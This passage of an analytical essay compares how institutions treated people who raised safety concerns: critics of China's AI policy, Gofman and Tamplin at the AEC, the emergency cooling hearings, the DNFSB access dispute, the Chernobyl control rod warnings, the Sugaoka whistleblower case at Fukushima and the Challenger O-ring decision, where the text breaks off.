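Much less is known about how China treats people who criticise its AI policy. The government asked for comments on draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Chinese lawyers and academics openly objected to parts of the draft, and the final version that July was more lenient towards developers. This shows only that officials accepted comments they had asked for, mostly on rules that companies found too strict.

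Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, has criticised the state's use of technology more directly. In 2020 she objected to facial recognition at the entrance to her housing estate and, by her account, local officials agreed to let residents enter in other ways. In 2024 she compared a proposed national internet ID to a surveillance device on everyone's online activity, and the social media platform Weibo removed her post. The ID scheme wasn't an AI policy, and two episodes involving a prominent professor can't show how officials would treat a lesser-known engineer.

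There seems to be no well-documented case of China punishing someone specifically for criticising how it manages the risks of frontier AI. Officials may tolerate such criticism, or few people may voice it in public. The censors who removed Lao's post could also have removed reports of other cases.

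## The US nuclear programme and its critics

Historians know much more about how the United States treated critics of its nuclear programme, because Congress questioned officials in public and the government later opened many of its files. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the programme from 1947 until January 1975. It built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and decided whether it was safe.

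### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, a year after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The law gave the agency a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and made weapons its main task.

Congress changed course in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build reactors. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), it did so because officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first and win over countries short of energy. They also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The Act required the AEC to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons.

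Having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power made some sense at the time, since its laboratories had most of the expertise and there was hardly any industry to regulate. The Soviet and Japanese governments also kept the two jobs close together. But the people who wrote the AEC's safety rules worked for commissioners who wanted reactors built. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, although its own safety advisers had reservations.

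Congress did little to push the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) towards stricter regulation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only congressional body that oversaw the AEC, and its leading members wanted nuclear power to grow faster. They complained more often about slow licensing than about weak rules.

### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman was a chemist and physician who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman from 1961 to 1971. In 1963 Gofman took charge of a new biomedical programme at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the AEC funded and the University of California ran. He and his colleagues were to study how radiation, including fallout from nuclear explosions, affected people. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of the programme's research groups.

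Tamplin's trouble with the AEC began when he criticised the physicist Ernest Sternglass's claim that fallout from bomb tests had killed some 375,000 American infants. In April 1969 Tamplin told colleagues that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold. But Tamplin estimated that fallout might still have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths.

John Totter, who headed the AEC's biology division, liked Tamplin's criticism but thought his estimates were wrong. He suggested publishing the criticism in the magazine *Environment* and sending the estimates to a technical journal, where experts would review them. That would have been a reasonable way to test the estimates, but most readers would not have seen them, and they were the part that embarrassed the AEC. Tamplin refused and published both in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the AEC did not try to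 stop him.

That autumn Tamplin and Gofman turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads a year from sources such as nuclear plants (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), they calculated that there would be 17,000 more cases of cancer a year if every American received that dose throughout life. A summary of the published version, *Low dose radiation and cancer* (Gofman and Tamplin, 1970), gives a minimum of 16,000 cases, including leukaemia. Tamplin and Gofman wanted the government to cut the permitted dose to a tenth.

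A rough calculation shows how such a small dose could lead to so many cases. Someone who receives 0.17 rads a year will have received about 5 rads by the age of 30. If each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, the rate goes up by 5%, and 5% of the roughly 320,000 Americans who died of cancer each year is 16,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of each rad. Gofman and Tamplin estimated this effect from the known effects of high doses, assuming that harm falls in proportion to the dose and that no dose is safe. They had no new measurements of low doses.

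AEC scientists replied that a dose spread over many years probably did less harm than the same dose received at once. They also pointed out that the limits applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant, so the whole country could not plausibly receive doses close to those limits. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that the expected releases from all the plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year. Gofman and Tamplin, however, had asked what the rules would permit.

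### What happened to their staff and funding

The commissioners considered making scientists at AEC laboratories clear their public statements in advance. Seaborg argued strongly against this, and they decided to let other experts answer Gofman and Tamplin. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin in December 1969 to change a paper he was due to present at a scientific meeting. Batzel was especially worried about a passage that called for a halt to building new reactors.

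Gofman and Tamplin became harsher too. They raised their estimate to 32,000 cases a year, urged the government to lower the permitted dose to zero, and accused their critics of incompetence and fraud. Gofman said there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official. Livermore's director told Gofman to stop sending libellous letters or leave the laboratory.

AEC staff wrote a paper on the pros and cons of taking action against Gofman and Tamplin. Seaborg thought that dismissing them would backfire. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. Gofman had lost two of his 12, but he did not consider this a reprisal because other departments had had equal or larger losses.

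Livermore blamed budget cuts and said that seven of Tamplin's staff had moved by mutual agreement. The cuts were real, but they hit Tamplin much harder than others, and the AEC never properly explained why his work had suddenly become a low priority. Walker concludes that the loss of Tamplin's staff was "retaliatory in intent and effect", though he could not establish who made the decision. Walker had no obvious wish to take Gofman and Tamplin's side. He wrote his book as the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, and he is scathing about the two men's rhetoric.

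According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, the AEC later threatened to withdraw $250,000 for Gofman's cancer research, the National Cancer Institute refused to replace it, and he resigned and returned to Berkeley. The same article dates Tamplin's loss of staff to 1972 and puts it at 12 of 13, but Walker's account is more reliable here because it draws on reports and official statements from 1970.

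### The National Academy's verdict

In January 1970 the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on low doses. Its committee reported in November 1972. Like Gofman and Tamplin, the committee assumed that harm was proportional to dose, but its estimate was lower. It calculated that about 6,000 more people would die of cancer each year, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000, if the whole population received the permitted dose.

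| Source | Exposure considered | Extra cancers a year in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | Everyone receives 0.17 rads a year | 16,000 to 17,000 cases |
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1970 | The same | 32,000 cases |
| Commissioner Thompson | Expected releases from existing and planned plants | Less than one case |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1972 | Everyone receives 0.17 rads a year | About 6,000 deaths |

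The Academy counted deaths, which makes the gap between its figure and Gofman and Tamplin's look somewhat larger than it was. It also called the permitted dose "unnecessarily high", because the country could get the benefits of nuclear power with far less exposure. Gofman and Tamplin were right that the limit was too loose, but they probably overstated the number of cancers it would allow. An obituary of Gofman in the Los Angeles Times said most of their conclusions had since been validated, which overstates the accuracy of their numbers.

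The AEC had already begun to tighten its rules by then. Its regulatory staff had proposed stricter limits before the public controversy began, but the Joint Committee had objected to putting numbers on them. In June 1971 the AEC overrode the committee and proposed a guideline that would keep the dose to someone living beside a plant at about a hundredth of the existing limit. That was a much bigger cut than Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. The AEC had punished at least one of them for their advice before adopting much of it, and Walker thinks their campaign helped bring about the cut.

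### Emergency cooling

Reactors can also release radiation in an accident. The fuel in a power reactor sits in thousands of thin metal rods, and water flows between them to carry away the heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the nuclear reaction stops but the fuel stays hot enough to melt. An emergency system has to flood the fuel with new water within about a minute. Otherwise the molten fuel could eventually burn through the reactor vessel and the building around it.

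The AEC relied mainly on computer calculations to show that these systems would work. It had planned to test one in a small working reactor in 1971, but the project fell years behind. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors dropped from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million by the end of the decade, partly because the AEC prioritized a new type of reactor.

In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested a simple model of a reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 12 feet. Steam blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of the water ran out through a broken pipe. The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the test didn't prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations.

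The AEC tried to keep the result quiet and did not tell the Joint Committee until two of its members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the question, the AEC issued interim safety rules. Every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them, though a few would have to run at slightly lower power.

### How outsiders questioned the officials

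The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the rules. Its members were not reactor specialists. Daniel Ford was in his twenties and had a degree in economics. Henry Kendall, a physicist, later admitted that at first he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of American reactor. They thought they didn't need to match all of the AEC's expertise, because one weak step would undermine its case. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the early 1970s, describes how they found a weak step.

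The AEC assumed in its calculations that the fuel rods would keep their shape in an accident. But in tests at its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the interim rules. If enough rods swelled, they could block the emergency water. The AEC cancelled funding for these tests in June 1971, soon after the results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" if it loses its water. When the UCS group visited Oak Ridge that November, they found that the scientists largely shared their doubts, and left with a stack of AEC documents.

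Local groups were raising the same objections in licensing cases around the country, so the AEC decided to settle the question in one national hearing. It opened in January 1972 and was in session for about six months of the next year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out that the AEC chose its own employees as the hearing board. The other participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utility companies and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups, for which the UCS provided the technical arguments.

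The AEC's own procedures allowed the critics to cross-examine its witnesses. Ford and the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, did much of the questioning. They could compare a witness's testimony with internal documents and ask whether he personally believed the rules were adequate. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge researcher, said he had reservations and named more than two dozen other specialists who shared them.

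Some of the doubters worked on the regulatory side of the AEC. Two of them, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in June 1971 that the calculations were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. Ford testified that he had been surprised by how many people inside the nuclear establishment disagreed with the official position.

These doubts showed that the AEC had claimed more confidence in emergency cooling than many of its own specialists felt. The public might not have learned this if witnesses at the hearing had only read out prepared statements. The doubts didn't show that emergency cooling would fail. Most of the AEC's task force thought the designs had a good margin of safety, and some of the dissenters mainly wanted more tests.

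Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, sued while the hearings continued. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), the complaint accused the AEC of ignoring its safety advisers and the heads of its own cooling research, and asked the court to halt operation of plants licensed under the interim rules. A federal judge dismissed the case and left the question to the AEC.

In December 1973 the AEC issued its final rules. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel rods' metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and made the required calculations stricter. The critics had wanted the AEC to stop issuing new operating licences, but it did not.

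The delayed reactor tests began in 1978 and suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations assumed. The UCS's 1971 warning that the systems were likely to fail now looks too pessimistic. But the AEC had licensed reactors before it had this evidence, and had cut off some experiments that could have provided it.

### The split of 1974

In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975. Weapons production and the development of nuclear power went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

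Walker and Wellock write that the AEC's conflicting duties gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator. Disputes over radiation, emergency cooling, environmental law and hot water from power plants probably did much of that damage. They gave Congress specific examples of the AEC treating safety questions as threats to its industry.

The energy crisis also mattered. Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, and President Richard Nixon wanted an agency to develop new sources of energy. He also hoped a separate regulator would license nuclear plants faster. People who thought the AEC was too lenient and people who thought it was too slow could therefore support the same law. The critics had made a strong case for separating the two roles, but Congress might well have taken longer to act without the oil shortage.

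The split left the weapons plants without an outside regulator. The 1954 Act had exempted them from licensing, and most remained exempt. The Energy Department inherited the plants and largely judged their safety itself.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over these plants. By 2018 it had about 100 staff, including eight inspectors based permanently at five sites. It can examine a site and recommend changes, but it can't order them. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each formal recommendation, so the Board's influence depends on good information and on the embarrassment a badly explained rejection would cause.

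In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which made that information harder to get. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) summarises its main restrictions:

- The Board's recommendations could not cover the safety of the department's own employees and contractors.
- Some facilities were off limits to its inspectors.
- Department staff could talk to the Board only after headquarters had told them what to say.

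The first restriction depended on what "public" meant in the Board's duty to protect public health and safety. The department took it to mean people outside a site. But an accident is likely to hurt workers first, and a danger to them may be an early sign of a danger to everyone else.

Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, denied that the order was meant to keep the Board out of any facility or withhold material it needed. The department argued that the law let it exclude places that could not endanger the public. The department would therefore decide which places those were, although checking such judgements was a large part of the Board's job. At a Board hearing in August 2018, Brouillette read a statement and left without taking questions, Exchange Monitor reported. Every Board member feared that the order would greatly reduce access to sites, documents and staff.

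As a result, the department kept some of the Board's staff out of safety meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The staff had long been able to attend these meetings.

Congress first told the department to consult the public and the Board about the order. In May 2019 the House Appropriations Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own investigators, to study the order's effects. In December, without waiting for the results, Congress changed the law to state that the Board's work included the safety of employees and contractors, and to confirm the Board's right to enter sites and obtain information. In March 2020 the Board told its staff, in DNFSB's *The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2020), that it read the change as allowing no exceptions to its right of access apart from the naval reactor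 programme, which had never been part of its remit.

That October, GAO reported that the original order had contained restrictions that were not in the Board's founding law. The department had revised the order by then, but concerns about access remained, according to Nuclear News. In 2022, nearly four years after the order, the department and the Board signed an agreement on how to work together. Congress had already restored the Board's access but had not given it the power to order repairs, so the energy secretary can still reject its recommendations.

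## Warnings about Soviet and Japanese nuclear reactors

American critics of nuclear power could question officials in public and compare their answers with internal documents. Soviet engineers who doubted a reactor's safety could do little more than write to the institutes and ministries responsible for it. The state designed, built, owned and inspected every Soviet nuclear plant. In Japan, private companies owned nearly all the plants, but the ministry that inspected them also promoted nuclear power.

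People in the Soviet Union and Japan reported problems with nuclear reactors years before the major accidents at Chernobyl in April 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The Soviet warnings concerned a fault that probably helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor. The best-known Japanese warning concerned hidden cracks, which had little to do with the later accident.

### How the control rods could raise power

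Chernobyl used a Soviet type of reactor called the RBMK. Neutrons split uranium atoms in its fuel, releasing heat and more neutrons. Graphite slowed the neutrons down, which made them more likely to split atoms, and water carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but it absorbed fewer when it boiled into steam, so the reaction could speed up and make still more steam.

Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below most of the absorbers to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. The core was 7 metres high, so a fully raised rod left about 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and the same below it. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes what could happen if an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button with nearly all the rods in this position:

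1. The rods started to move down, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.
2. The graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of each channel.
3. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up in the lower part of the core.
4. The absorbers were entering the top of the core at the same time, but if the reaction was strong near the bottom, they didn't slow it enough to make up for this.

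The danger depended on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Later calculations showed that pressing the button slowed the reaction strongly at a margin of about 30 rods but sped it up for the first eight seconds at a margin of seven. The rules set a minimum of 15. During the test that ended in the explosion, the margin fell to between six and eight, according to a government commission's account in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

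### Warnings from 1975 to 1984

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which developed nuclear weapons and reactors, set up a commission on the RBMK's safety. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. The commission asked for more calculations and quicker research, but Soviet investigators later found that nobody had carried out its recommendations. Operators of other RBMKs did not learn the real causes of the accident.

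Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the one that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction. It thought "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods to get rid of the water below the graphite and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise. The investigators believed these measures might have prevented the accident.

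The reactor's design institute wrote to the plants on 2 February 1984, in a letter that Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. It called the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. It added, as reassurance, that nobody had seen the effect when all the rods dropped together and some were already partly inserted. The institute suggested that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody added this suggestion to the operating rules, and it would have been a poor safeguard anyway, since it could have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

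These warnings came from people with access to the data and stayed within official channels. Public criticism was harder. Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, objected in a 1979 article to concentrating nuclear plants near cities. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that "they gagged Academician Dollezhal". Dollezhal's article was about where to put reactors, so his treatment doesn't show what would have happened to someone who published the flaw in the rods.

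### What the operators knew

Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, was on the mailing list for the 1984 letter. Yet in July 1986 he told the Politburo that he hadn't known the reason for the 15-rod minimum, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. He may not have read the letter, or may not have seen why it mattered. The letter was highly technical, and it didn't mention the 15-rod rule or that pressing the emergency button could destroy the reactor.

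Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that his staff thought the minimum margin was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the IAEA's advisers came to the same conclusion. The operators also couldn't easily check the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and no alarm sounded when the margin was too low.

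The split between ministries made it easier for information to get lost. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for the reactor's design, while the Ministry of Energy ran the plant. When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for 104 equipment failures at Chernobyl over five years, a deputy minister from the design ministry answered that the station wasn't theirs.

The Soviet Union had no independent regulator to pass warnings on. The state committee for nuclear safety had grown out of a unit in the ministry that designed the reactors. It approved a safety report for Chernobyl's Unit 4 that listed no departures from the safety rules, although the design broke many of them. Pay at the plant depended on how much electricity it produced, which gave staff a reason not to look for problems that might require a shutdown.

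### The 1986 report that blamed the operators

On 3 July 1986 the government commission on the Chernobyl accident told the Politburo that the RBMK reactor had serious design flaws, including in its control rods. It ranked the operators' mistakes first among the causes, but it also reported experts' advice that foreign inspectors would "ostracize" the RBMK.

In late August a Soviet delegation presented its account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The delegation blamed "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. It disclosed that steam could speed up the reaction but left out the flaw in the rods. The Kurchatov Institute had prepared this account. That spring the institute had considered 13 explanations for the explosion and confirmed only the one involving the rods, according to Nikolai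 Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International.

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) published its first report, INSAG-1, the following month. The group had agreed the text with the Soviet experts, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). It found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop another, though it warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. The group had little choice about relying on Soviet data, but it could have given less weight to the Soviet view of who was to blame.

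Outsiders soon used the data the delegation had released in Vienna to work out what it had left out. Some analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for another cause, and some in the West suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

### How INSAG-7 changed the verdict

Steinberg had joined the Soviet nuclear regulator, and in 1990 he led a new investigation for it. He says the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the reactor's recorded data. A senior judge instead let his team use the evidence from the criminal case. This evidence was radioactive and kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court. Many specialists inside the nuclear ministry also helped, including some at the Kurchatov Institute.

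INSAG published his commission's report as an annex to its own revised account, INSAG-7, in 1992. It withdrew or qualified several of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so; it didn't affect the accident |
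| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They disabled protection against low water in the steam drums | Protection at a lower water level still worked |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, but they didn't know the main reason it was dangerous |

INSAG still held the operators partly responsible. When they couldn't reach the planned power level, they ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of stopping to reconsider. INSAG called such unapproved changes the most reprehensible part of their conduct. It also blamed the reactor's design, poor safety analysis and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

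The cause of the surge is still uncertain. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40 and the first power alarms came three seconds later. That timing fits the rod explanation. INSAG thought that the rods were probably decisive but that the loss of cooling water flow may have contributed. It also argued that the exact trigger mattered less than the fact that people had known about such a flaw for years and left it in place.

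The correction reached far fewer people than the original. For instance, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had based two reports on INSAG-1, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Dyatlov, who went to prison for his part in the accident, also disputed INSAG-7. He said it repeated an error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

### Secrecy, money and chance at Chernobyl

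Secrecy helps to explain why the operators didn't know about the flaw in the rods and why other plants learned so little from Leningrad. But the designers did know about the flaw, so secrecy can't explain why they left the rods unchanged. They seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. INSAG found that this view was widespread, and Steinberg's commission found that the designers had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

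Money and industrial capacity also shaped the decision to use the RBMK. Planners had compared three reactors for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled design in 1968, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. Steinberg adds that Soviet factories couldn't make enough of the large steel vessels another type of reactor needed. The government wanted nuclear power quickly so it could export more oil and gas.

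Within about six weeks of the accident, officials announced technical fixes for the remaining RBMKs. They doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, added absorbers to the core and kept most rods at least 1.2 metres inside it. The government commission admitted that the measures would make the plants less economical. Engineers could have made at least some of these changes before the accident if someone with authority had accepted the cost.

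The Chernobyl accident happened when it did partly by chance. A delay kept the reactor at half power for about 11 hours before the test, and a by-product that absorbs neutrons built up in the core. Operators raised more control rods to compensate, which made an emergency shutdown more dangerous. But INSAG thought that a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have caused nearly the same accident, so with this reactor design, an uneventful test that night might only have postponed it.

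### Kei Sugaoka and the Japanese regulator

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, a contractor to the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). In 2000 he told Japan's nuclear regulator about a cracked steam dryer that he believed TEPCO was hiding, according to The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011). A steam dryer removes water droplets from steam on its way to the turbines. The tip-offs also described videotapes edited to conceal repairs, according to a newsletter from NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

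The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) gives the dates. The whistleblower's letter of 3 July 2000 included his real name and address. It was about falsified reports of cracks in another part, the steel shroud around a reactor's core. The regulator asked TEPCO about it the next day, and within hours TEPCO replied that it couldn't confirm the problem. Government inspectors found nothing in September. In December the regulator again told TEPCO to look into it.

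The regulator also broke government policy by revealing Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO, the company he had accused. Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses* reports that a law to protect whistleblowers was already in force, and that Sugaoka was fired and effectively shut out of the industry. It isn't clear whether he lost his job before or after he wrote to the regulator.

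The public heard nothing until 29 August 2002, when the regulator announced that TEPCO had falsified inspection reports for years. TEPCO admitted it the same day. The regulator's officials said they had needed time to protect the whistleblower and hadn't known whether they had the right to investigate. The first excuse is hard to believe because the regulator had leaked his name. The second is more plausible because the false reports concerned TEPCO's voluntary inspections, but the regulator could have asked the government to clarify its powers well before two years had passed.

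TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, but the company then gave them advisory posts, according to *Culture of Complicity* (2011). Other executives accepted demotions and later took jobs with TEPCO's business partners. In 2003 TEPCO had to temporarily shut down all 17 of its reactors, which hurt the company much more than the personal penalties hurt most of its managers.

### The whistleblower law of 2004

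Japan's parliament passed a general Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004, after this and several other corporate scandals, and it came into force in 2006. The Act forbade employers to dismiss workers for reporting certain kinds of lawbreaking. Its requirements were stricter for reports made outside the company, and strictest for reports to the press. An employee could report inside the company if she believed there was a violation. To go to a government agency, she needed reasonable grounds. To go to the press, she had to meet a further condition, such as an imminent danger to life or a good reason to expect that the company would destroy evidence.

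The Act originally set no criminal penalty for retaliation, so a dismissed worker had to go to court. The Diet did not agree to add criminal penalties until 2025. Sugaoka had also needed officials to keep his name secret and to check his claims without depending on TEPCO, and a ban on dismissal could not guarantee either.

### What the Diet's commission found after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and had legal power to demand documents. It had to use that power to obtain evidence of collusion from the regulator, which had failed to respond to several requests.

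In July 2012 the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulator had asked power companies what they wanted before introducing rules. On one occasion the regulator told the companies they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

According to the commission, the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave no specific order to fix it. The commission found that this was partly because the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

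The falsified records that Sugaoka reported did not cause the meltdowns. The cracks were a separate safety problem, and the tsunami would have flooded the site even if every inspection report had been accurate. Design mattered more, because the plant stood too low and important electrical equipment was in places that could flood. The earthquake's size, magnitude 9, was also partly bad luck.

Secrecy did play some part. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. It did not tell the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. An earlier report might have led to better protection, but the regulator had known for years that flooding could cut the power and had not acted.

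### Culture as an explanation

In a foreword to the report's English version, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it to habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better.

Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. Critics also noticed that the Japanese version lacked this passage. Kurokawa may have wanted his countrymen to examine themselves, but foreign readers could easily conclude that the accident held no lessons for them.

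Curtis's objection is persuasive because people in the same culture made different choices. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which belongs to another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre. Its builders had put it on higher ground, partly because one engineer insisted, and its reactors shut down safely. Sugaoka also questioned authority, though he is a weaker example because he was a Japanese-American who had worked for an American company. Soviet officials had also ignored warnings and protected their industry, so this behaviour does not depend on Japanese culture.

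The commission's evidence about the regulator doesn't depend on Kurokawa's foreword. In 2012 Japan replaced its old regulator with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had made the same separation in the 1970s.

The new authority has since handled a warning much like Sugaoka's. In February 2025 a whistleblower reported that Chubu Electric had picked data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The authority questioned the company from May, and in December Chubu said it had confirmed the misconduct, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies but delayed doing so in this case, partly to protect the whistleblower. The old regulator had given the same excuse in 2002. This time, however, the investigation took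 months instead of years, and there is no public sign that officials gave the company the whistleblower's name.

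## NASA's shuttle disasters and confidential reporting in aviation

Japan's old nuclear regulator gave Kei Sugaoka's name to the company he had accused. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report problems more safely, by sending an account of their own mistakes to the space agency NASA. NASA normally removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the report. It was much worse at handling bad news about its own spacecraft. It lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board. Both times, engineers had worried beforehand about the fault that caused the accident.

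### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings. Hot gas got past one of the inner rings as early as the shuttle's second flight, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent its joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring out to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs out more slowly.

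On 27 January 1986 Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would probably be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off the next morning. They asked for a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, later questioned the main participants.

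The coldest launch until then had been a year earlier, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told NASA that he had found grease "black just like coal" between the rings after that flight. Soot in the grease meant that hot gas had leaked past the first ring. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he couldn't quantify the effect of the cold. He and his colleague Arnie Thompson had been trying to get better data since October.

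Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the second ring would still seal the joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson went through their evidence again, with photographs and a sketch, until they realised they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching.

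Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a rocket was ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't do it.

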